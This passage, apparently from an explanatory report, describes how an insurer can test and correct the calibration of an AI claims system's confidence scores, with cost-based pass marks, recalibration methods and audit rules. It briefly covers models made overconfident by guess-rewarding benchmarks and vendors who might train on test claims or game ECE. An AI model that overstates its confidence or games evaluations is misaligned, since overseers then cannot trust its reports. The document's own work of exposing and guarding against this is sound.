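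The second missing item is the outcome. The insurer may wait months for disputes, and it will never hear about some wrong payments. This justifies limited testing of a new product, but it cannot explain the gaps in the published evidence. Benchmark questions come with answers, and a researcher must know the outcomes to calculate an AUROC. Calibration can still be hard to assess in two cases where the outcomes are known. Some medical tools give points instead of probabilities, and points can rank patients but cannot be calibrated until someone converts them to probabilities. Some datasets contain extra cases of a rare disease, which hardly affects the AUROC but changes the base rate and therefore the measured calibration.

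A third reason, limited access, only partly explains why calibration is missing. Vendors do withhold information, and Michael and colleagues could not get usable token probabilities from several commercial models. But six of the nine models that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked have openly available weights: DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3. Anyone with enough computing power, including the developers, can calculate token probabilities for these models. All seven developers could also have prompted their models to state a confidence level.

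In 2024, OpenAI introduced SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. It compared models' stated confidence with their accuracy and found every model it tested overconfident, according to *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*. Some later model reports give accuracy on SimpleQA but omit the comparison. Developers may prefer not to publish an unflattering result that their competitors don't publish either. This motive is plausible, but nobody has produced direct evidence for it.

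### Disagreement over metrics and limits

A reviewer who wants to test calibration has to choose among ECE, its smoothed versions, the Brier score, and the calibration intercept and slope, and decide how large an error is acceptable. Experts disagree about these measures, and the choice of bins alone can push an ECE above or below a fixed limit. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues write that there is generally no scientific consensus on acceptable thresholds or error rates across different uses of AI.

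They argue that these choices involve value judgements as well as statistics. Their example is an app that claims to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. Because melanoma is so rare, an app that always answered "no melanoma" could have a similar accuracy across the whole population. Choosing a better metric requires a value judgement about how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to alarm a healthy person.

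The same argument makes disagreement a weaker excuse for omitting calibration in particular. Nobody has agreed on an acceptable accuracy for claims systems either, yet the insurer's reviewers would readily report accuracy. The ECB also prescribes its calibration test without setting a general pass mark. Few experts would object to a reliability diagram that shows the number of cases at each point, whichever summary number they prefer.

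Disagreement better explains the missing results for long answers and agents, where reviewers must first decide what counts as one output and what makes it correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense separate these cases from multiple choice, short answers, mathematics and code, where a confidence score and a right-or-wrong judgement are enough to measure calibration. Most benchmarks in the model reports they checked use these simpler formats, and they attribute the missing results there to "convention, not difficulty."

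### Benchmarks that reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation based on incentives. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability *p* of being right, it scores *p* points on average by guessing and none by abstaining, so guessing is better whenever *p* is above zero. The paper proves that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the possible answers.

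"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, used a ten-point scale with partial credit, but its rubric may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains an invented fact.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model about a confidence target, *t*, in each question. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score for answering is

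*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. For 0.75 the paper lists a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.

Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly and have a one-in-three chance of guessing each of the other 30 correctly. One abstains on those 30, while the other guesses and gets 10 right and 20 wrong.

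| Grading | Model that abstains | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 70 | 80 |
| Target of 0.5, penalty 1 | 70 | 60 |
| Target of 0.75, penalty 3 | 70 | 20 |
| Target of 0.95, penalty 19 | 70 | −300 |

The last row matches the insurer's costs. Settling a claim without a check saves £20 if the decision is right. If it is wrong, the insurer loses £400 but still saves the £20, a net loss of £380, which is 19 times the possible gain. A vendor that trains its model to do well under the first row's grading is therefore training it for costs very different from the insurer's.

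Anthropic's net score for factual questions is the same as the grading in the second row, apart from the scale. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. It would look like an improvement on plain accuracy, but its net score was slightly lower, within the margin of error.

Right-or-wrong grading is a good explanation of why models guess, but a weaker one of why nobody measures calibration. It penalises a model for abstaining, but a model can guess, state a confidence of 0.33 and lose nothing, because the grading ignores the stated number. A developer who makes that number more accurate doesn't move up the leaderboard, which may be reason enough to spend the effort elsewhere. Kalai and colleagues establish the incentive to guess with a proof and a list of benchmarks, but neither can show that a different grading scheme would lead developers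 to report calibration. The connection to an insurer's review is weaker still, because the reviewers aren't competing on a leaderboard. The grading would affect them mainly through the vendor's evidence, which will consist of whatever the benchmarks measure.

Confidence targets could also help with products that show no confidence score. Kalai and colleagues suggest comparing accuracy and error rates across several targets, and call the desired result behavioural calibration. The insurer could instruct its system to decide a claim only if it is more than 75% confident, then repeat the same claims with a 95% target. For claims the system decides at 75% but not at 95%, between 75% and 95% of its decisions should be correct. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models would pass this test.

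### Habit, and a test without an owner

The last explanation is organisational. The developer reports accuracy, the reviewer checks the developer's results, and a claims manager picks the decision threshold after approval. Each could reasonably assume that someone else has compared the scores with outcomes. The gap can be wider when a vendor is involved. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* recommends that model providers establish that their confidence signals are reliable and that downstream developers decide how to use them. Under this division, the provider tests general questions and the insurer sets a threshold for water damage, so neither tests the scores on water damage claims.

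The evidence for this explanation is thin, since it would have to come from inside organisations, but a similar split in research lends it some support. Machine-translation researchers have tools that estimate the quality of a translation without a reference translation. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that these estimates could serve as confidence scores, yet researchers rarely report them beside BLEU, the standard measure of translation quality. The two describe calibration generally as a specialism whose methods outsiders seldom adopt. Banking practice is also consistent with the explanation, since ECB rules make it clear that a bank's validators are responsible for the default test.

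Habit and unclear responsibility probably explain the published omissions best, because they apply even to teams with the scores, outcomes and expertise to test calibration. Responsibility can be unclear even though validation includes outcomes analysis, because reviewers can treat an AUROC alone as outcomes analysis, and people may neglect a task that isn't assigned to anyone in particular. This is an argument by elimination, and a survey of actual review files could overturn it.

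### When leaving it out is reasonable

Some reviewers leave calibration out for good reasons. The simplest is that no decision depends on the values of the scores. For example, handlers may decide every claim without seeing the scores, or the scores may only set the order of a queue.

A test can also cost more than it could save. Suppose senior staff had to decide 1,000 past claims from scratch at £20 each, which would cost £20,000 in total. For a system like System C, correcting the threshold saves £28,000 per 1,000 claims, so the test would pay for itself after about 700 claims. If the insurer planned a trial of only 300 claims, it could skip the test and have handlers check every claim for £6,000, but this reasoning would no longer apply once the trial grew.

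Another argument is that users want one direct answer and dislike hedging, so some overconfidence is useful. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* replies that this confuses the confidence a system calculates with what it displays. A designer can hide the confidence score from customers and still use it to decide which cases go to a person. This is a convincing reason to test calibration, but only where there is such a decision to make. The paper also accepts that perfect calibration may not be desirable in every use.

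A weaker reason is the expectation that better models will fix the problem on their own. The same paper cites a study of models with between 0.5 billion and 70 billion parameters, in which the larger models were no better calibrated. That study looked at how errors accumulate as a model writes, rather than comparing confidence scores with correctness. But Michael and colleagues did find reasoning models better calibrated than chat models on one test. Even if progress helps on average, the insurer still won't know whether a score of 0.95 from this year's product means 95% on its own claims.

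### Which obstacles a review team can remove

The review team can remove most of these obstacles. Without a regulator's permission, it can add calibration to its own checklist, name the person responsible, and draw a reliability diagram from the scores and outcomes behind an AUROC. It can set its own limits based on what errors and checks cost, and test on closed claims instead of waiting for new ones. The insurer can also make access to the scores a condition of purchase, though a small customer may not have the bargaining power to insist.

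Other obstacles need new methods or better data. Reviewers have no settled way to score a long answer with many acceptable versions, or to combine an agent's confidence over many dependent steps. No statistical method can recover outcomes that nobody records, although random audits can supply some of them. Methods for changing the incentives on public leaderboards already exist, but the benchmarks' owners would have to adopt them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that research on free-form answers should proceed alongside reporting on simpler tasks, not delay it. For the insurer, the simpler task is the decision to pay or decline, which has a right answer that reviewers can score against, even if no one yet knows how best to score the letter explaining it.

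## How to add a calibration test to an existing review

The insurer already has an owner for the claims system, independent reviewers, an approval committee and a stock of closed claims. A calibration test adds a little work for the owner, reviewers and committee, and makes further use of the closed claims.

| Stage | Who | What the test adds | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Head of claims, as owner | A list of decisions that use a score, with the costs of checks and errors | Score-use statement |
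| Evidence request | Reviewers and purchasing staff | Scores, outcomes, test population, results by type of claim | Vendor's file, with gaps noted |
| Independent test | Reviewers and senior claims staff | A test on the insurer's own claims, against a pass mark fixed beforehand | Dated plan, then results |
| Approval | Committee | Limits on claim type, score and version | Signed approval with an expiry date |
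| Monitoring | A named claims manager | Random checks of automated claims, with triggers for action | Quarterly results and version log |

### Intake

The head of claims lists every decision that will depend on a score. The claims system has four. A claim with a high confidence score is settled without a check, and one with a low score moves up the handlers' queue. A high dispute probability leads to a phone call, and the dispute probabilities together determine the reserve. The queue depends only on the order of the scores, but the other three decisions use their numerical values, so both kinds of score need a calibration test. If no decision used the values, the statement would include that fact and the test could end there.

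The statement also includes the cost of a check and of a missed error. The £20 and £400 in earlier examples were rough guesses. Suppose the finance team now times the checks, goes through past errors and arrives at £4 per check and £50 per missed error.

### Evidence request and vendor terms

For each test case, the reviewers ask the vendor for the output, the score, the correct answer, the date, the type of claim and the version of the system. An ECE alone is not enough, because the reviewers can't break it down by type of claim. They also ask where the cases came from, who decided the correct answers, which cases the vendor left out and what the base rate was.

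A quick chart of the confidence scores can expose errors in the data. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an annotation tool that assigned a confidence of 1.0 to every label it read from older files, so those labels all looked certain.

A vendor may have little reason to supply any of this after the sale, so the insurer should ask for these terms in the contract:

- a score and a version number with every output, which the insurer may store
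- the right to test the system on the insurer's own claims, which the vendor may not use for training
- notice of any change to the model, its instructions or its scoring method
- access to the old version until the new one has passed the insurer's test
- permission to correct the scores before acting on them

These terms follow from what the test needs, and a small customer may get only some of them. US banking guidance supports the general idea but offers no wording. The Federal Reserve considers it sound practice to keep comparing a vendor model's outputs with outcomes, and notes that a bank can use the results to support adjusting the output. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* advises hospitals to keep their own record of the version in use instead of relying on the vendor's.

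Permission to correct the scores may be harder to get for regulated products. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* notes that, under the FDA's framework for planned changes to AI devices, modifications follow specifications that the vendor set in advance. A hospital may therefore have less freedom than an insurer to rescale a product's scores.

### Deriving the pass mark from costs

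Settling a claim without a check saves £4 but risks £50. If the proposal has a probability *p* of being right, the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × £50. This is less than £4 only if *p* is above 0.92, so the proposals that the insurer accepts without a check must be right more than 92% of the time.

The system's score of 0.95 appears to be well above this threshold. The table shows what happens to the 500 claims with that score, half motor and half household.

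| Policy | Cost of checks | Missed errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automate all, if the scores were right | £0 | 25, costing £1,250 | £1,250 |
| Check all | £2,000 | None | £2,000 |
| Automate all, with the actual errors | £0 | 70, costing £3,500 | £3,500 |
| Automate motor, check household | £1,000 | 10, costing £500 | £1,500 |

Someone who trusted the scores would expect automation to save £750 compared with checking everything. It would actually lose £1,500.

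An average cost can hide differences between types of error. Suppose wrong payments cost £30 and wrong refusals £100, and there are five wrong payments for every two wrong refusals. The average is still £50, but payments break even at an accuracy of 0.87 and refusals at 0.96. The insurer could set separate pass marks or rule out automatic refusals. BNP Paribas Cardif, the insurance arm of a French bank, says on its website that AI cannot automatically decline a claim. The example here keeps the £50 average.

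The calculation also assumes that a check catches every error. If handlers catch only 80% of errors, each check is worth less and the break-even accuracy falls to 0.90. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewed cases would come out right 90% of the time, and calculated how much their results depended on this. The review policy they chose for Sonnet 5 would still have met its target with human reviewers who were right 68% of the time, but the policy for GPT-5.6-Luna required 89% accuracy, which left almost no margin below the assumed 90%.

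*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper, proposes measuring how often reviewers accept the system's errors and how often they change its correct outputs. The insurer could measure both by adding some claims with known answers to the handlers' normal work.

### The independent test

Before they see any results, the reviewers write a plan and file a dated copy with the committee. The plan specifies 1,000 recent closed claims that the vendor has never had. Senior staff will decide each claim again without seeing the system's proposal, and the reviewers will report motor and household claims separately. A type of claim passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the system's accuracy at a score of 0.95 is above 0.92.

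Chatrath and colleagues applied a similar rule in their clinical test. The policy for the model GLM-5.2 reached 76.2% against a target of 76%, but its lower confidence bound was 72.5%, so it did not qualify.

This rule also shows how many claims the test needs. With 250 motor claims, the system passes if it makes at most 11 errors. If it is really right 96% of the time, it has about a 70% chance of passing. With 500 motor claims, the chance rises to about 95%. An insurer that can run only the smaller test should expect to reject a system this good about 30% of the time.

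The plan has to list the types of claim in advance. If the reviewers searched through twenty types after the test, and the system were right exactly 92% of the time on each, there would be up to a 40% chance that at least one type passes by luck.

If a system produces hundreds of different scores, someone also has to choose the decision threshold. Chatrath and colleagues chose it using half of their cases, then tested it unchanged on the other half. A threshold that only just met the target on the first half often failed on the second, so they aimed five percentage points above the target. Across all the targets they tried, this raised the share of policies that qualified from 46% to 95%.

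If the system fails, the reviewers may not lower the pass mark or move the threshold and count the same claims again. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation* forbids relaxing a threshold once the test errors are known, and Chatrath and colleagues require new cases after any such change.

### Approval for motor claims alone

The 500 claims as a whole and the household claims both fail, because their intervals are entirely below 0.92. Motor claims pass, with an interval from 0.928 to about 0.98. Even at the lower end, 250 motor claims would contain about 18 errors, costing £900, which is less than the £1,000 it would cost to check them.

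The committee can therefore approve the tested version to automatically settle motor claims with a score of 0.95 for twelve months. Handlers continue to check household claims. This costs less than checking all 500 claims or automating all of them.

The approval depends heavily on the cost figures. If motor claims really are right 96% of the time, automation pays as long as a missed error costs less than £100. At the lower end of the interval, it pays only up to about £55. The earlier guesses of £20 and £400 would have raised the pass mark to 0.95, and the motor claims would have failed. The committee should see these limits next to the result, particularly if the finance team based its £50 on only a few past errors.

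### Recalibration

Recalibration uses cases with known outcomes to fit a rule that converts each score into a more accurate one, without changing the model. Whoever fits the rule should set some of these cases aside to test it.

Platt scaling fits the same regression that produces the calibration slope. For the claims system the rule is

new log-odds = 0.146 + 0.575 × old log-odds

A score of 0.95 has log-odds of 2.94, which become 1.84, or a probability of 0.86.

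Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a single number, the temperature. The best value here is about 1.57, which turns a probability of 0.95 into 0.87. When a language model chooses among several options, the developers divide each option's raw score by the same temperature, so the model's first choice stays the same.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of being right. It sorts the cases by score, calculates the share correct at each score, and merges neighbouring groups wherever that share falls as the score rises. The claims system's three groups are already in order, so each group's new score is its observed share correct. If there were also 40 proposals at 0.85, of which 26 (65%) were correct, that share would be lower than the 70% at 0.75. The method would then merge the two groups and give both a score of 236/340, or 0.69.

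| Method | New scores for 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55 | What it cannot repair |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.86, 0.69, 0.56 | Errors that a shift and a stretch of the log-odds cannot describe, such as a bulge in the middle |
| Temperature scaling | 0.87, 0.67, 0.53 | Scores that are all too high or all too low; for a yes-or-no event, 0.50 always stays at 0.50 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.86, 0.70, 0.55 | Scores in the wrong order, which it merges, losing any difference between them |
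| Observed share correct | 0.86, 0.70, 0.55 | |

Isotonic regression matches the observed shares exactly, but this doesn't show that it will do best on new claims. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes it as more powerful than Platt scaling but more prone to overfitting, which means learning chance patterns in the sample. For example, if the 15 highest-scoring claims in a small sample all happened to be right, isotonic regression would give new claims with similarly high scores a score of 1.

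#### How many cases recalibration needs

Estimates of the data needed vary widely. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, Khan and Misri (2026) recalibrated Laya, a model that chooses among options the user defines, such as categories of support ticket. Temperature scaling came close to its best result with about 10 labelled cases per group of similar questions, while Platt scaling needed about 20 and isotonic regression about 80. They used synthetic questions labelled by another language model, so recalibrating on real cases may well take more.

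*Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models* (Brown, Malin and Davis, 2026) applied a published sample-size guideline to a readmission model used at three Tennessee hospitals. The large urban hospital needed 14,224 cases and had 42,303. One smaller hospital needed 16,461 and had 3,187, and the other needed 15,299 and had 905. Platt scaling on the smaller hospitals' own data brought calibration closer to the ideal, but the results varied more from period to period. Pooling the data did not help much because the urban hospital supplied at least 88% of it.

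Khan and Misri looked for the point at which the average error stops falling much, while the guideline is meant to give a precise estimate of the correction. In the claims system, with 1,000 claims, the 95% interval for the slope of 0.58 is about 0.44 to 0.71, so the scores clearly need to move closer together. With 40 claims, the interval would be about −0.1 to 1.2, and the reviewers could not tell whether the scores needed correcting. A correction based on a few dozen cases may improve a very bad set of scores, but that is too few cases to show that the correction is right.

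#### Choosing a method

No recalibration method is best everywhere. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of methods in nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular and image data. Smooth methods, including Platt scaling on the log-odds, generally beat those that sort scores into bins. But on one large set of conventional models, no method consistently improved on leaving the scores unchanged.

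Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, reported weaker results for Platt scaling. Across 21 types of model, it improved log-loss, a proper scoring rule that heavily penalises confident errors, in only 49.8% of cases, and it often made strong models worse. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) found that isotonic regression worked best for four of five models that predict which telephone customers will leave, while temperature scaling failed.

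Comparing the Brier score before and after recalibration, on claims not used for fitting, is a better guide than any general ranking of methods. As Berta and colleagues explain, rescaling cannot add information about which outputs are correct, so an improvement in the Brier score must come from better calibration. If the method loses information by merging scores, that loss makes the Brier score worse.

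#### Separate corrections for separate groups

Applying the same correction to all questions can make calibration worse. Laya was overconfident by 22 percentage points on questions with many options and underconfident by five percentage points on questions with three to five options. Using a single temperature raised its overall ECE from 0.073 to 0.173 because the groups needed opposite corrections. Using a separate temperature for each group reduced the average error across groups from 0.143 to 0.073.

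Khan and Misri then set a confidence threshold, aiming to get at most 10% of the accepted answers wrong. With the original scores and one threshold, the model could answer 6.9% of the questions. With recalibrated scores, it could answer 46.3%. But with the original scores and a separate threshold for each group, it could answer 45.4%, so nearly all of the gain came from treating the groups separately. The insurer's motor-only approval works the same way and needs no recalibration.

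#### What rescaling leaves unrepaired

Even with a corrected score of 0.76, handlers would have to check every household claim. To automate some of them, the insurer needs a score that separates good household proposals from bad ones. Rescaling seldom helps with this. In *Knowing What You Know* (2026), recalibration repaired a model's confidence scores but raised the AUROC only from 0.662 to 0.672. A separate estimate of whether the model knew the answer reached 0.845.

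In *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Singapore bank OCBC built such a score for invoices and order forms. It combines signs of whether the text is legible, whether a value is in its usual place on the page, whether the value passes basic rules and whether a second model reads it the same way. With errors limited to 10%, the score allowed 49% to 72% of fields to be approved automatically, compared with 0.1% to 7.0% using the models' own confidence. For household claims, the insurer could similarly check whether the invoice total matches the claim and whether the file gives a date for the damage.

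### Monitoring after approval

Once motor claims settle automatically, the insurer needs random audits to find the errors that nobody reports. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) recommends the same for automatic decisions to release software changes. The claims manager has a computer pick 200 automated motor claims each quarter, about 15 a week, and handlers decide them without seeing the system's answer.

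The sample has to be random. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* calls checking every case unrealistic and suggests sampling those where something looks wrong, such as scans on which the radiologist overruled the AI. This finds errors with little effort, but it cannot be used to estimate how common they are. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that such sampling also misses cases in which two automated components make the same mistake, and recommends including ordinary cases.

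If the system is still right on 96% of motor claims, a sample of 200 will contain about 8 errors. At the break-even accuracy of 92%, it will contain about 16. The margin of error at 96% accuracy is about 2.7 percentage points. The insurer could act when a sample contains 14 or more errors. That threshold would produce a false alarm in about 3% of quarters, and would catch a fall to 92% about 74% of the time and a fall to 90% about 94% of the time. A small decline could easily go unnoticed for a quarter or two. A collapse to 76%, the accuracy on household claims, would show within weeks, because each weekly batch would contain three or four errors instead of fewer than one.

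| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| Up to 13 errors in 200 | Continue |
| 14 to 24 errors | Check another 200 within a month and look for the cause; recalibrate if the scores still rank claims well |
| 25 errors or more | Restrict: handlers check all motor claims until the system passes a new test |
| New version, instructions or scoring method | Restrict until the new version passes |
| A second failed test within a year, or no type of claim above 0.92 | Withdraw automatic settlement |

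If the true accuracy were exactly 92%, the chance of 25 or more errors would be only about 2%, so that result is strong evidence that automation is losing money.

Recalibration is the right response to only some problems. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) gives rules for credit models that were set before any experiments were run. If a simple shift of the scores repairs most of the error, the likely cause is a change in the base rate. If calibration stays poor after recalibration, the relationship between the borrowers' details and their defaults may have changed too. In that case, the insurer would go back to checks while the vendor retrains the model. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* recommends a similar range of responses, from review to withdrawal, depending on the risk.

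Some statistical methods update the evidence after every case instead of every quarter. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) presents one that limits false alarms no matter how long it runs. The method can miss a change that follows a long stable period, and it is insensitive just after launch. The insurer should therefore check more claims than usual in the first weeks, whichever method it uses.

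#### After a model update

An update can change the scores without any visible sign. Informa Connect's *How to validate AI outputs without a right answer?* (2026), written for bank risk managers, lists events that should trigger a new validation, including unannounced changes by the provider, new safety filters and a change to the model that judges the answers. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) advises keeping a fixed set of cases, rerunning it after every version change, and pausing or going back to the old version if results get materially worse.

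A fixed set is useful for detecting changes, but it gets older every year and the vendor may eventually tune the system to it, so the insurer should add recent claims. Running both the old and new versions on these claims can save money, because any difference in accuracy must come from claims on which the two versions disagree. If they disagree on 15 of 250 claims, senior staff need to decide only those 15 to compare the versions' accuracy. They also need to review claims that the new version would automate and the old one would not.

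Not every change requires a new test. When only the costs or the target change, Chatrath and colleagues recalculate from existing records. When the definition of success changes, they re-score the saved runs, provided these contain enough information. They run the agent again when the agent, its tools or the kind of case changes.

### Low-risk uses and systems without scores

A system that only sorts mail or orders a queue does not need 1,000 expert decisions. The Federal Reserve accepts that for an immaterial model, a bank may do little more than list it, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. For such a system, the insurer could record that no decision depends on the score's value, name the person who must report any change of use, and check 50 high-scoring cases.

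Fifty cases can reveal a gross calibration error. If the scores are 0.95 and the system is right 95% of the time, it will make seven or more errors in only about 1% of such samples. If its true accuracy is 76%, it will do so in about 97% of them. But 50 cases cannot justify automation under the insurer's costs. Even if the sample contained only one error, a true error rate of 9% would remain plausible, and a system that is right 96% of the time has only a 13% chance of making no errors in 50 cases.

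If a product gives no score and the reviewers cannot obtain one, they can use the accuracy for each type of case instead. For a rule that automates small motor claims and sends everything else to a handler, they need only the share of small motor claims that the system gets right. The pass mark is still 0.92, but the rule cannot pick out doubtful claims among them.

For letters and summaries, which may have no single right answer, Informa Connect recommends running the system repeatedly on a fixed set of cases and reporting the average and the spread. Its example is a mean faithfulness of 0.88 over twenty runs, with a standard deviation of 0.04 and a threshold of 0.85, below which a person reviews the output. This can be used in place of a calibration test, but it measures quality and consistency and cannot show whether the system is less confident when it is wrong.

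### Organisations that have tried it

The best-established precedent is the ECB's annual comparison of default probabilities with defaults. Accounts from other organisations are thinner.

The example closest to the insurer's case comes from BNP Paribas Cardif. In *Making LLM outputs defensible for insurance AI governance*, Souaidi describes a tool that sorts customer comments into topics. His team applied Platt scaling to 30 to 40 labelled examples per category, used repeated resampling to estimate the uncertainty, and released the tool to a small group first. He presents calibration as part of getting a prototype through a governance review.

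This account comes from someone who worked on the tool, and it appears on the website of Domino, which sells the platform the tool runs on. It doesn't include calibration results from before or after the correction, or what the governance team asked for. In *From data science to AI engineering*, Souaidi calls the tool a "production-ready prototype", so it may not have been in full use. The account is reasonable evidence that an insurer's engineers saw calibration as useful for a review, but not that the scores became accurate. With 30 to 40 examples, the correction for any category would be very uncertain.

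The OCBC team's work is much better documented, but it used public datasets instead of the bank's own documents. Jin and colleagues note that financial institutions already have to check samples of automatically approved items, and that these checks could supply fresh labels for recalibration. The Tennessee study examined a model in live use, but for research and not as part of an approval. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026), which describes a prototype for reading medical records in insurance claims, leaves the calibration of its confidence scores to future work. None of these accounts follows a system from a calibration test to a changed approval decision.

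### Objections

The most practical objection is cost. The test takes £20,000 of senior staff time, at £20 a claim. Automating a motor claim saves £4 but loses an average of £2 to errors, so the insurer must automate 10,000 motor claims to recover the cost. Each quarterly sample costs another £800, which takes 400 more automated claims to recover. For a small insurer, it may be cheaper to keep checking every claim.

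For an insurer that would otherwise automate every claim with a score of 0.95, however, limiting automation to motor claims saves £2,000 per 500 claims, so the test pays for itself after 5,000 claims. Unhelpful scores can also waste money by prompting unnecessary review. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026), people checked a language model's classification of patients' treatments. Estimates based on the model's stated confidence consistently overstated how many errors remained. Anyone waiting for the estimated error rate to fall below 5% would have reviewed 84% of the patients, although the true rate had fallen below 5% after 63%.

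The insurer can also make the test cheaper by starting with the handlers' original decisions. Suppose these differ from the system's proposals on 80 of the 500 top-scoring claims. Senior staff could decide those 80 and a random 100 of the rest, for £3,600 instead of £10,000. But the handler and the system may have made the same mistake on some claims where they agree. Even if senior staff found no such mistakes among the 100 claims, the rate could still be about 3%, which is a lot when the pass mark allows only 8% errors.

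A calibration test could also create false assurance, since a committee that sees the word "calibrated" may stop asking about anything else. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) warns that neither calibration, nor a successful repair, nor a clean audit is "a certificate of safety". Reviewers can reduce this risk through how they word the result. It is much harder to read too much into "Motor claims scored 0.95 were right 96% of the time on version 4.2" than into "the system passed calibration". The monitoring triggers also remind the committee that the result can expire.

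ECE is vulnerable to gaming because a constant score can bring it close to zero. Because it is an average, it can also improve while the largest calibration gap in any group of scores grows. In *Calibration Meets Reality* (2025), Platt scaling reduced ECE from 0.157 to 0.039, but the largest gap rose from 0.36 to 0.46. The group with that gap may have been very small, so chance could explain some of the rise.

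The insurer's pass mark is harder to game because it counts errors among the claims that would go unchecked. A vendor that inflates its scores will fail, and one that lowers them all to 0.75 will have no claims to automate. Reporting the total cost next to the number of automated claims makes both tactics visible. People inside the insurer can still cheat by dropping awkward claims from the sample, so the reviewers should draw the sample themselves and account for every claim in it. Each new test also needs claims the vendor has never seen, because a vendor that got hold of the test claims could train its system on them.
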